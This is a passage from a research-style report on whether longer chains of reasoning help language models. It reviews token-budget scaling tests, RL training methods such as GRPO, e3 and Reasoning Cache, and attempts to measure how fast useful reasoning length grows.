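Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, accuracy there is 50%, and each tenfold increase up to that point added 10 points. The trend predicts 60% at 1 million tokens. If the model actually scores 55%, the slope is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. If it reaches 57% at 10 million tokens, where the trend predicts 70%, the slope has fallen to 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35. If it never improves after that, the ceiling is 100 times N. Qwen's ceiling after training with the 8,000-token cap was about 2 times N, counting only that last stage of training.

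Tillman expects higher ceilings in subjects where a model can easily recognize partial progress, such as mathematics and cybersecurity. The definition of compute extrapolation covers any learned way of using more computation, including a larger number of cooperating agents, so it need not involve a longer chain of thought. Outsiders usually can't measure compute extrapolation because laboratories don't publish how much computation their models use per task in training.

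### Tests at very large budgets

The largest public tests use agents. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 30 million tokens per run. The newest were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each call to a model allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens, and when the accumulated text exceeded 130,000 tokens, the program replaced earlier parts with a summary written by the model.

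Larger budgets helped on some tests and hardly mattered on others:

| Test | Budgets compared | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 |

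Longer reasoning doesn't account for all of these gains. A run could submit up to 999 answers, and the researchers credited its best answer so far, so the curves could not fall even if a model abandoned a correct answer. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. In half the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was right.

On Humanity's Last Exam, much of the benefit seems to come from extra attempts. The models solved 41.7% of questions when they used the whole budget in one run. When the same budget was divided among ten independent runs, 60.6% of questions were solved in at least one run.

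FrontierMath gives better evidence that long serial reasoning helps. Ten shorter runs raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones. But the test had only 12 problems, so the 11.7-point gain from a larger budget is about 1.4 problems.

Many runs stopped making progress well before using up their budgets. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92% to 100% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

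Gains last longer on cybersecurity tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on them rose by about the same amount each time it doubled the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that around 8% of its shorter tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million. AISI expects performance on such attacks to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

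Part of this growth reflects the size of the tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more computation on a given task from completing larger tasks that need more computation anyway. AISI found that the computation an agent needs for a task rises with the time a skilled person would take to do it. A rising curve can therefore mean that larger tasks now fit within the compute budget, not that more reasoning improves answers to the same question.

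METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, nevertheless sees some reason to think that newer models reach scores at high spending that older ones could hardly reach however much was spent. That would fit Tillman's account, but people outside the laboratories don't know the training limits, so they can't tell how much of the improvement is extrapolation.

### How both findings can be true

An agent can use a very large token budget without writing a long chain of reasoning. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the token count included what the model read as well as what it wrote. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens of context in each of 100 calls uses 10 million tokens, even if it reasons only briefly in each call.

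*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning in one long chain with its reasoning in shorter stretches. The model received 64 separate multiplication problems in one prompt and had up to 49,152 tokens to solve them in order. In a single chain, its accuracy fell steadily to below 5% by the last problems. For the shorter stretches, a program cut the reasoning every 2,048 tokens and kept only the question and at most 256 tokens of earlier work or notes.

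| What the model kept | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The whole chain | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| A few recent tokens and a summary by an untrained model | 72.9% |
| A few recent tokens and a summary by a trained model | 82.2% |
| A few recent tokens and an exact statement of progress | 87.5% |

The problems didn't depend on one another, so the decline didn't come from earlier wrong results causing later ones. Unanswered problems counted as wrong, so some of the decline came from the model no longer working through the list. Deleting old text alone restored most of the lost accuracy.

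That is a wide task. A deep problem would be a harder test because the notes would have to preserve every result that later steps need. But Cao and Xie also found gains on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, where reasoning with periodic summaries scored 10 points higher than a single chain with 128,000 tokens in total. They trained the summarizer on stretches of only about 4,000 tokens and left the reasoning model unchanged.

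| Evidence | What became longer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zavidnyi and colleagues | One chain, past a known cap | Little gain beyond the cap |
| *LEAPS* | One chain after a long input | Little change between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens |
| Cao and Xie | A series of short stretches with summaries | Gains up to 128,000 tokens |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Agent runs with summaries and repeated answers | Large gains on some tests, almost none on others |
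| AISI | Agent runs on cybersecurity tasks | Gains past 10 million tokens |

None of these tests has a leading model reason in one unbroken chain far beyond a known limit on its training length. Most of the evidence on very large reasoning budgets comes from systems that shorten their context as they go.

A single chain could still extrapolate if training taught the model a procedure that works at any length. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) analyzes this in simplified models that learn gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate through repeated small steps. Short training chains can teach these models the exact step, which they can then repeat beyond the trained length. If they learn the step only approximately, their error may stay bounded, grow steadily or grow exponentially as the chain gets longer.

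An approximate step can look accurate in training but fail on longer runs. If each step increases an error by 1%, the error is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps but about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. In some of the cases the paper analyzes, training on longer chains makes long runs worse until the model learns the exact step.

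## Which training methods make longer reasoning useful?

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, even when the reward depends only on the final answer. Some of the added length is useful, because the model learns to check its work and try other approaches. But a flaw in a common training formula can also add tokens without improving accuracy.

### How training lengthens reasoning

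GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, then makes the tokens in right attempts more probable and those in wrong ones less probable. Suppose a model makes eight attempts. In six of them it answers directly, and two of those answers are right. In the remaining two attempts it checks its first answer, finds a mistake and corrects it. Half of the eight attempts are right, so each right attempt gets a credit of +1 and each wrong one −1. The credits for the direct attempts add up to −2, and those for the attempts with a check add up to +2. After the update, the model checks its answers more often, which makes its chains longer on average.

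Penalizing wrong attempts can also lengthen reasoning. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *e3* that penalizing a wrong attempt makes the token that ends it less probable at that point. Other tokens, such as a "Wait" that begins another check, must then become more probable. If the check leads to the right answer, the next round of training rewards it.

The added length isn't always productive. *Re²* (2026) found that chains from DAPO, a widely used relative of GRPO, grew through more self-checking, error correction and switching between approaches. Wrong chains were noticeably longer than right ones because in many failed attempts the model kept trying to repair a flawed beginning.

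### Growth caused by the formula

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced some of the growth to a single division. GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt, so the push on each token is

push per token = credit ÷ number of tokens in the attempt

When a wrong attempt's credit of −1 is divided by its length, each token receives −0.001 in a 1,000-token attempt but only −0.0001 in a 10,000-token attempt. Training therefore discourages long wrong attempts less strongly than short ones, and wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right attempts, training encourages the short ones most strongly. The researchers found the same division by length in five open implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't call for it.

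Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with each formula. At first, replies grew longer as the reward rose under both formulas. Under GRPO, replies kept growing after the reward began rising more slowly. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and kept the model about as accurate. It also made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test problems.

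Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong attempts roughly balance in GRPO, so the effect there is small. In GSPO, a newer algorithm, right attempts dominate the updates, and the same division makes replies shorter and shorter. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the total and the divisor both grow with length, so the division alone doesn't determine the effect on reply length. It argues that negative credit alone is enough to encourage longer replies.

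One way to test whether longer replies are useful is to prevent the growth and see whether accuracy suffers. Liu and colleagues did this by correcting the formula, and accuracy held up. But Setlur and colleagues found a case where the growth did help. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When they removed the penalty for wrong attempts, replies stopped getting longer, the model tried fewer solutions, and its accuracy was lower. Their version of GRPO already gave every token equal weight, so the length bias can't explain the growth that the penalty produced.

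### Raising the cap in stages

Some developers begin training with a low token cap and raise it later. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR this way in 2025, starting from the R1-distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The cap was 8,000 tokens at first, 16,000 from step 1,040 and 24,000 from step 1,520. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% before training to about 33% after the first stage, about 38% after the second and 43.1% after the third. The average over five mathematics tests rose from 48.9% to 57.0%.

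The same team used the method for programming. According to *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, a page about the team's models, DeepCoder-14B improved from 54% to 58% on LiveCodeBench as its cap rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

These figures don't show how much the higher caps contributed, because each stage also added training. The right comparison is with a model trained at the highest cap from the start. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which staged caps did better than a constant cap of 16,000. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) cites another in which staging reduced final accuracy.

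Starting training with a low token cap may help by making the model use its tokens better. During DeepScaleR's first 1,000 steps, the reward rose while replies became shorter. Qu and colleagues compared the versions from the first two stages and found that the one trained with an 8,000-token cap reached correct answers sooner at nearly all budgets. The danger is budget internalization, in which a model trained with a low cap learns to stop when it should continue.

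The DeepCoder page reports that the model works with a budget of 64,000 tokens, twice its highest training cap, and attributes this to ignoring cut-off attempts during training. Zavidnyi and colleagues recovered little accuracy by ignoring cut-off attempts, but they used a cap of 8,000 tokens, which cut off most attempts before training began. DeepCoder's much higher cap may have left more long, successful attempts to learn from.

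Nvidia's ProRL trains a model with a prolonged run of reinforcement learning on a broad set of problems. In tests by Setlur and colleagues, its 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 23.1% for the R1-distilled model of the same size.

### Learning to search: e3

Setlur and colleagues also tested whether open models benefit from reasoning beyond their training token budgets. They ran ten models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2025, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which they estimated at roughly 1.5 to 2 times the training budgets. They then scored the replies after cutting them at various lengths. Accuracy hardly rose between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The models with additional reinforcement learning, including DeepScaleR, gained little more from extra length than a small model trained only to imitate R1's reasoning.

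The researchers' own recipe, e3, aims to teach a model a search procedure that keeps working when it has more tokens. A simple model shows when such a procedure can succeed. Suppose a language model makes up to k guesses, each wrong with probability p, and always recognizes a right one. If the guesses are independent,

P(success) = 1 − pᵏ

If each guess is independently wrong with probability p = 0.8, the chance that at least one is right is 20% with one guess, 67% with five and 89% with ten. A model that can't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones gains little from the extra guesses. It can improve only by making better guesses.

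Countdown suits this kind of search because one line of arithmetic is enough to check a proposed solution. Models trained on the game with caps of 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at budgets 8 to 16 times as large. But checking the product of two five-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it again, and on that task, 16 times the budget raised accuracy by no more than 2 points.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on multiplications that included checks of intermediate steps. After that, reinforcement learning did lengthen the model's replies, and larger budgets helped. However, the examples came from stronger models and may have taught the model to multiply better as well as to check its work, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being able to check.

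The last part of e3 is a curriculum that raises the difficulty of the problems and the cap together. The researchers first trained models on easy mathematics problems with three different caps:

- **4,000 tokens:** the model did best at a test budget of 4,000 but gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000.
- **8,000 tokens:** the model made the best use of larger test budgets.
- **16,000 tokens:** the model did worse at 16,000 than the one with the 8,000-token cap did at that budget.

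Long attempts make learning harder because a single reward at the end must guide many more choices. But if a length cap cuts off most attempts, training penalizes the search the model should be learning. Adding hard problems to training with an 8,000-token cap therefore reduced performance on AIME 2025 at 32,000 tokens, even though it raised accuracy at 8,000 tokens on problems like those in training.

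As a rule of thumb, Setlur and colleagues choose the smallest reasonable cap B for which

accuracy at 2B ≤ 1.2 × accuracy at B

If a model gets 40% right with 8,000 tokens and 46% with 16,000, a cap of 8,000 satisfies the rule. If it instead gets 60% with 16,000, that cap would penalize too many good attempts.

Following this rule, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones with a cap of 16,000. Its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025, and from 22.2% to 24.7% on the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The trained model continued to improve with budgets of up to 32,000 tokens, and it used the extra tokens better than when the researchers prolonged its reasoning with "Wait".

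Most of the gain seems to be greater reliability on problems the original model could sometimes solve. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of AIME problems solved at least once rose only from 65.2% to 67.2%. The researchers interpret this increase as evidence that the model also found new solutions. They say repetition was the main obstacle to longer reasoning, because beyond a certain length the model tended to copy earlier parts of its chain of thought.

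### Rewarding progress

With a reward for the final answer alone, a useless detour earns as much as the decisive step. Meta reinforcement fine-tuning, the method that Qu and colleagues propose, adds a reward for progress within the chain. They divide the reasoning into stretches at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and measure how much each stretch changes stop-now accuracy:

progress = stop-now accuracy after the stretch − stop-now accuracy before it

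If a stretch raises stop-now accuracy from 40% to 55%, its progress is 0.15. A later stretch that only confirms the result has a progress of 0, and one that lowers accuracy from 55% to 30% has a progress of −0.25. A stretch earns a reward if it makes a correct answer more likely, even if it doesn't contain the answer. During training, the program stops a chain after a random number of stretches, then samples both immediate answers and continuations from that point.

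The researchers applied this to two small models with a cap of 16,000 tokens:

| Further training | Starting from DeepScaleR, 1.5B | Starting from R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| Reward for the final answer | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Added reward for progress | 55.9% | 47.1% |
| Added penalty for length | 50.8% | not reported |

*Average accuracy on five mathematics tests, from Qu and colleagues.*

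The paper correctly describes the gain as two to three times that of standard training, but the difference is only about one percentage point in each case. The model also needed fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy. Average length stayed around 5,000 tokens during training with either reward, so these models improved without writing longer chains.

The explicit length penalty lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Developers have still used length penalties in 2026, but in more flexible forms, as in the training of Kimi K3 and Inkling. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a length penalty among the steps of a chain according to how much progress each one makes toward the correct answer.

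It is less clear whether rewarding progress helps beyond the training cap. Qu and colleagues extended reasoning chains to 32,000 tokens by adding "Wait" and measured normalized regret, which is 100% minus the average accuracy the model would have if stopped at each point in the budget. Their method had the lowest regret, but regret can fall even after accuracy stops rising. For example, if accuracy averages 35% over the first 16,000 tokens and then stays at 45% for the next 16,000, regret falls from 65% to 60% even though accuracy did not improve during the second half.

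### Cleaning up training examples

Many models first learn long reasoning by imitating examples, and some of these examples continue well after they have established the answer. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether that extra text makes the examples worse for training. They collected correct reasoning chains for 4,780 mathematics problems, generated by two large models, Qwen3-235B and a DeepSeek model. A third model deleted the reasoning after the point where the answer had enough support, leaving the earlier reasoning and the final answer unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller models on the original or the shortened chains.

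| Model and source of the examples | Original chains | Shortened chains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen chains | 36.3% | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeepSeek chains | 41.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen chains | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek chains | 81.3% | 83.3% |

*Average accuracy on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and GSM8K, from He and colleagues.*

The improvement for Llama is large and appears on all three tests. The evidence for Qwen2.5-Math is much weaker. With the Qwen chains, all of its average gain came from AMC 2023, where it solved three more problems out of 40. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 1.4 points.

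Length alone doesn't explain why shorter examples help. When the researchers removed similar amounts of text from the DeepSeek chains at random points, Llama averaged 29.0%, far below its result with the uncut chains. Random cuts can remove steps that the answer depends on. This fits Zavidnyi and colleagues' finding that training on chains cut off at a fixed length is harmful, while training on naturally short ones isn't.

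Part of Llama's gain may come from fewer loops. The researchers tested all models at a temperature of 0, where small models that imitate long reasoning often repeat themselves. Cleaning the DeepSeek chains reduced Llama's average reply length from 4,967 to 1,942 tokens. The study shows how to reduce unproductive reasoning, but it didn't test larger budgets, so it doesn't show how to make very long reasoning useful.

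The benefit did last into later training. When the researchers continued with GRPO, the Llama model that had learned from cleaned examples stayed ahead at every point they measured over 40 steps. (They had cleaned these examples with a small, cheap model that learned to predict where the large one would cut.)

### Training on short stretches

Two other methods avoid training on very long unbroken chains of reasoning. In both, a program periodically clears most of the model's earlier reasoning, so the model can continue for a long time while each stretch stays within a length it was trained on.

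In *Reasoning Cache*, the model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, and starts the next stretch with only the problem and the summary. Reinforcement learning trains it to use these summaries better. Before this training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 39.8% on the November 2025 HMMT with 16,000 tokens. The trained version scored 66.3% with 192,000 tokens and nearly 70% with 512,000. Most of the improvement didn't require the training, since the original model reached 56.7% with summaries at 192,000 tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a cap of 32,000 tokens, with summaries added afterward, gave 60.2%. With 256,000 tokens per attempt, the trained model also solved, in at least one of 16 attempts, nearly 35% of the difficult problems that the original model had failed in all 256 independent attempts.

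In The Markovian Thinker, Aghajohari and colleagues trained the R1-distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens. Each new chunk begins with the problem, a short piece of the opening and about the last 4,000 tokens of the previous chunk, rather than a separate summary. Training capped the total at 24,000 tokens, but accuracy on competition mathematics kept rising up to 128,000. A model with ordinary training at the same cap leveled off near 24,000. A further 150 steps with a total cap of 96,000 brought accuracy on AIME 2024 to 49%, with an average of 36,000 tokens per solution. The researchers estimate that training with chains averaging 94,000 tokens would take 7 months on a single H100 processor, compared with 27 months for ordinary training. Without specific training, the method worked less well on crosswords, because the model can lose words it has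 already found.

### How far each method reaches

Several of these methods raise accuracy within the training cap, but fewer have clear gains beyond it. In the table, the training cap is the maximum total length of one attempt, except in *Reasoning Cache*, where it applies to each stretch.

| Method | Model size | Training cap | Largest test budget | Result beyond the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged caps, DeepScaleR | 1.5B | 24,000 | about 32,000 | Little gain on mathematics |
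| Staged caps, DeepCoder | 14B | 32,000 | 64,000 | Works on programming; size of gain not given |
| e3 | 1.7B | 16,000 | 32,000 | Accuracy on mathematics still rises |
| Reward for progress | 1.5B | 16,000 | 32,000, with "Wait" | Lower regret; gain in accuracy unclear |
| Cleaned examples | 3B and 7B | none stated | not varied | Not tested |
| The Markovian Thinker | 1.5B | 24,000 | 128,000 | Accuracy on mathematics still rises |
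| *Reasoning Cache* | 4B | 16,000 | 512,000 | From about 40% to nearly 70% on HMMT |

Among methods that use a single unbroken chain of reasoning, e3 has the clearest result on mathematics, but its gains extend to only twice the training length cap. On Countdown, where checking is easy and the caps were very short, its gains extended to 8 to 16 times the cap. *Reasoning Cache* reports that gains from earlier methods based on selected problems and curricula usually level off at three to four times the training budget.

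Clearing the context allows useful reasoning to run much longer, but it doesn't always beat a long single chain. On AIME 2025, the model from *Reasoning Cache* scored 74.9%, while two other 4-billion-parameter models scored higher with a single chain. Qwen3-4B-Thinking reached 81.3% with a limit of 81,000 tokens, and Polaris-4B, whose developers had extended its context window, reached 79.4% with 90,000. The *Reasoning Cache* model did better than both on the newer HMMT problems, a set of olympiad questions, and science questions, although it was trained only on mathematics.

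The largest model that any of these teams trained has 14 billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to leading models. Two results are encouraging for the methods that clear the context, though. Without any special training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b almost matched its usual accuracy when Aghajohari and colleagues made it reason in chunks of 16,000 tokens. According to *Reasoning Cache*, another team has used the paper's training method to improve the proof-writing of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was already specialized for long reasoning.

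## How fast is the useful length of reasoning growing?

Newer models can make use of more reasoning tokens than older ones, but published figures don't show how fast useful length is growing. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, plots models' scores on several benchmarks against the tokens used. Scores level off past a certain number of tokens, and newer models tend to score higher and can use more tokens. But the trend line averages the ten best models at each level of token use, so it doesn't show how any single model's score changes as its token budget grows.

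### What a tester would have to measure

Useful length belongs to one model on one kind of task, so a growth rate requires the same test for several generations of models. A tester would give each model the same problems with budgets of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 tokens and so on, let it reason in one unbroken chain, and note the budget at which accuracy stops rising. If that budget grows from L₁ to L₂ in t months,

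doubling time = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(L₂ ÷ L₁)

Growth from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens in 18 months would be three doublings, or one every six months.

The problems have to require long reasoning from every model, because better models often need fewer tokens for the same result. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from a research organization that tracks AI progress, it took o4-mini about 43 million tokens at high effort to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million at low effort. (These are totals for the whole test, not the lengths of single chains.)

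If the test problems are too easy, the measured useful length of reasoning can fall even as models improve. Suppose an old model levels off at 60% accuracy with 32,000 tokens, while a new one reaches 95% with 8,000 and has few problems left to solve. The measured length has fallen by three quarters, but the new model may be able to reason usefully for much longer on harder problems.

Sorting finished chains by length doesn't measure useful length either. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of finding the best explanation for a set of facts, did this for three recent models. On inputs of more than 2,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 27.5% of the time without written reasoning, 85.8% with chains of three or four steps, and 33.3% with eight steps. The paper warns that long chains also indicate harder cases, so the same selection problem keeps these figures from showing that the useful length is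 about four steps.

### LongCoT

*LongCoT*, a benchmark from 2026, comes closest to the right kind of problem. Experts designed its 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and an answer that a program can check. To solve one, a model has to work through a network of interdependent steps, which takes tens to hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. Leading models can handle each step by itself, so *LongCoT* attributes failures to the length of the reasoning.

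When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 had the best score, 9.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.1%. That is about 245 and 153 problems.

Even a low error rate per step could produce this score. If a typical problem took 1,000 steps and the model never repaired a mistake, a score of 9.8% would correspond to about one error in 430 steps. If a problem took 100 steps, the rate would be about one in 44. For comparison, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 9,800 steps when it added up long lists. In *LongCoT*, though, the model also has to decide which step comes next and find the earlier results it needs, so wrong plans and lost information may cause many of the failures.

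Some failures may also come from limits on output length. A model that can write at most 100,000 tokens will fail a problem that needs 200,000, however well it reasons.

A single score per model isn't enough to determine its useful length. GPT-5.2 might have stopped improving at 50,000 tokens, or it might still have been improving when its token budget ran out. Testers would have to run the same problems at several budgets to find out which. Both models date from late 2025, so their scores are a baseline for measuring progress but weak evidence about current models. Scores from later generations would show how much more often models now succeed at this length, but not how much their useful length has grown.

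*R-Horizon* builds problems of this kind by combining existing problems so that later ones depend on earlier ones. As models improve, a tester could lengthen the task by joining 2, 4, 8 or more problems.

### Reasoning lengths since late 2024

Most published figures give the number of tokens a model wrote or the largest budget a tester allowed, both of which are easier to collect than useful length. Both have grown since late 2024. Epoch AI found that even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning extended thinking on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20, for a total increase of 20 to 60 times. A 2025 Epoch AI newsletter also reported that models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer.

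That growth has not been steady. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, according to Epoch AI. A drop in length like this can come from better training and doesn't mean that the newer model's useful length is shorter.

The table combines these figures with results from earlier sections.

| Model | Test | Largest budget, in tokens | Where gains stopped | Source |
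|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version (January 2025) | AIME | 16,000 | About 12,000 | Zhou, Ling and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Mathematics and science | 64,000 | Larger budgets still tended to help | Epoch AI |
| Ten open models, 1.5B to 32B (2025) | AIME 2025 | About 32,000 | About 16,000 | Setlur and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Epoch's set of benchmarks | 32,000 | Not measured | Epoch AI |
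| Qwen3.5-4B (2026) | AIME | 64,000 | Still rising above 8,000; average length 27,300 | Zavidnyi and colleagues |
| Six models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | FrontierMath, as agents | 10 million per run | Average still rose between 1 and 10 million | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | Artificial Analysis index | Max effort, 11 times the tokens used at low | Little change from xhigh to max | Artificial Analysis |

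*Dates are those of the models, not of the tests.*

The roughly 800-fold difference between 12,000 and 10 million, 14 months apart, is not a meaningful measure of growth in useful length, because the smaller figure is the length of one chain, while the larger one counts everything an agent read and wrote.

The rows for small open models on AIME are the most comparable. The ten models from 2025 stopped gaining accuracy at about 16,000 tokens, while Qwen3.5-4B used far more than that on average and benefited from the extra tokens. Useful length has probably grown in this group, but Qwen also needs many tokens for problems that other models solve with fewer, so part of the increase may be a wordier style. The tests also used different sets of AIME problems and different token budgets, so the results are not enough to estimate a growth rate.

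Comparing models is also difficult because some have token budgets and others have named effort levels. Epoch AI lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to 32,000 reasoning tokens but GPT-5.4 at "xhigh", which is not a fixed number of tokens. GPT-5.2 has five reasoning levels and can summarize its context to continue past one context window, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. A GPT-5.2 run can therefore be longer than any single chain of reasoning in it.

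### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon has the longest record of any related measure. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* gives time horizons of 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 270-fold increase. The two models came out about three years apart, so the time horizon doubled every four to five months on average.

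Reasoning models seem to have sped up this growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends for METR's time horizon and three other measures of ability. On three of the four, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models fit best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

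Longer chains of thought may not explain the acceleration. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's faster trend seems to begin in February or March 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. Several models without built-in chains of thought are also on the faster trend. Epoch also notes that laboratories increased reinforcement learning and the computation used to run models over the same few months, so the timing can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. Epoch's three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and laboratories have concentrated their training.

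A long task also does not always require a long chain of reasoning. A programmer might take eight hours to fix 40 separate faults in a piece of software. An agent could spend 3,000 tokens on each, saving the corrected file before moving on. The job would take 120,000 tokens of reasoning in total, but no single chain would exceed 3,000. The agent can also run the software after each change, which catches mistakes that a model reasoning alone might miss. Some tasks that are short for a person require a long chain from a model. A person may see the trick in a puzzle within minutes, while a model writes 50,000 tokens to find it.

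Agents can also fail at long tasks for reasons unrelated to the length of a chain. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* tested 15 models and concludes that keeping up productive work, preserving progress and completing partial solutions are major difficulties, in addition to reasoning about each step.

Still, the time horizon may be some evidence about useful length. Redwood Research expects that on tasks within a model's ability, cost grows in proportion to the size of the task, as it does for a person paid by the hour. On larger tasks, performance levels off, and further progress takes more and more computation. More capable models can take on larger tasks before this happens. If that is right, METR's trend partly reflects growth in how much computation models can use well, but it doesn't show how much of that computation has to be sequential.

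In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure closer to this idea, called the expenditure horizon. An agent trying to improve a piece of software might make faster progress per dollar than a person at first, but then slow down. The expenditure horizon is the amount of money at which both would have made the same progress. To find it, testers measure how the agent's performance rises with spending and estimate how much progress a person would make for the same money. The measure shows when more computation stops being competitive, but it can also change with wages or token prices, even if the model's reasoning stays the same.

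### Long runs in mathematics and cryptography

Recent research results show that elapsed time is a poor measure of the length of reasoning. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took 88 hours and about 10,000 agents, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), but the length of the longest unbroken chain of reasoning is unknown. It could have been a few thousand tokens if the system relied on combining many small results, or it could have filled an entire context window.

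The context window does set an upper limit. At 100 tokens per second, a model that wrote continuously would fill a million-token window in less than three hours. Over 88 hours it would produce about 32 million tokens, so it would have to clear or summarize its context many times.

Estimates of computation suggest that the Navier–Stokes run used many more agents in parallel than other AI solutions, but that each agent perhaps did not reason for much longer. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) estimates that the run took 6.5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and cost $2.7 million. Nine other problems took 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations on average, at a mean cost of $110, and the most expensive took 8 × 10¹⁹. Divided equally among 10,000 agents, the Navier–Stokes total comes to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations each, which is within the range for a single solution to one of the other problems.

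Binder calls the estimates highly uncertain, because laboratories don't publish the necessary data. A few agents may also have done far more work than the rest. If later agents built on earlier agents' results, the complete argument could contain a much longer sequence of dependent steps than any one agent wrote.

The attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, looks more like sustained work on one line of thought, though the longest unbroken chain is unknown here too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. More than one copy of the model may have been running. A single chain written at 100 tokens per second would come to about 22 million tokens in 60 hours. If those tokens alone cost $100,000, the price would be about $4,600 per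 million, far more than laboratories charge. Most of the money probably paid for parallel work or for repeatedly reading the same long context.

*ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports a third case, GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns ways to cover a network with loops. OpenAI released the prompt, which told the model to spend at least 8 hours on the problem and let it divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents. The eight hours were partly an instruction, and they don't show how long any one agent's chain of reasoning was. The proof is short, but its length doesn't show this either, since a model may explore many dead ends before it finds a short proof.

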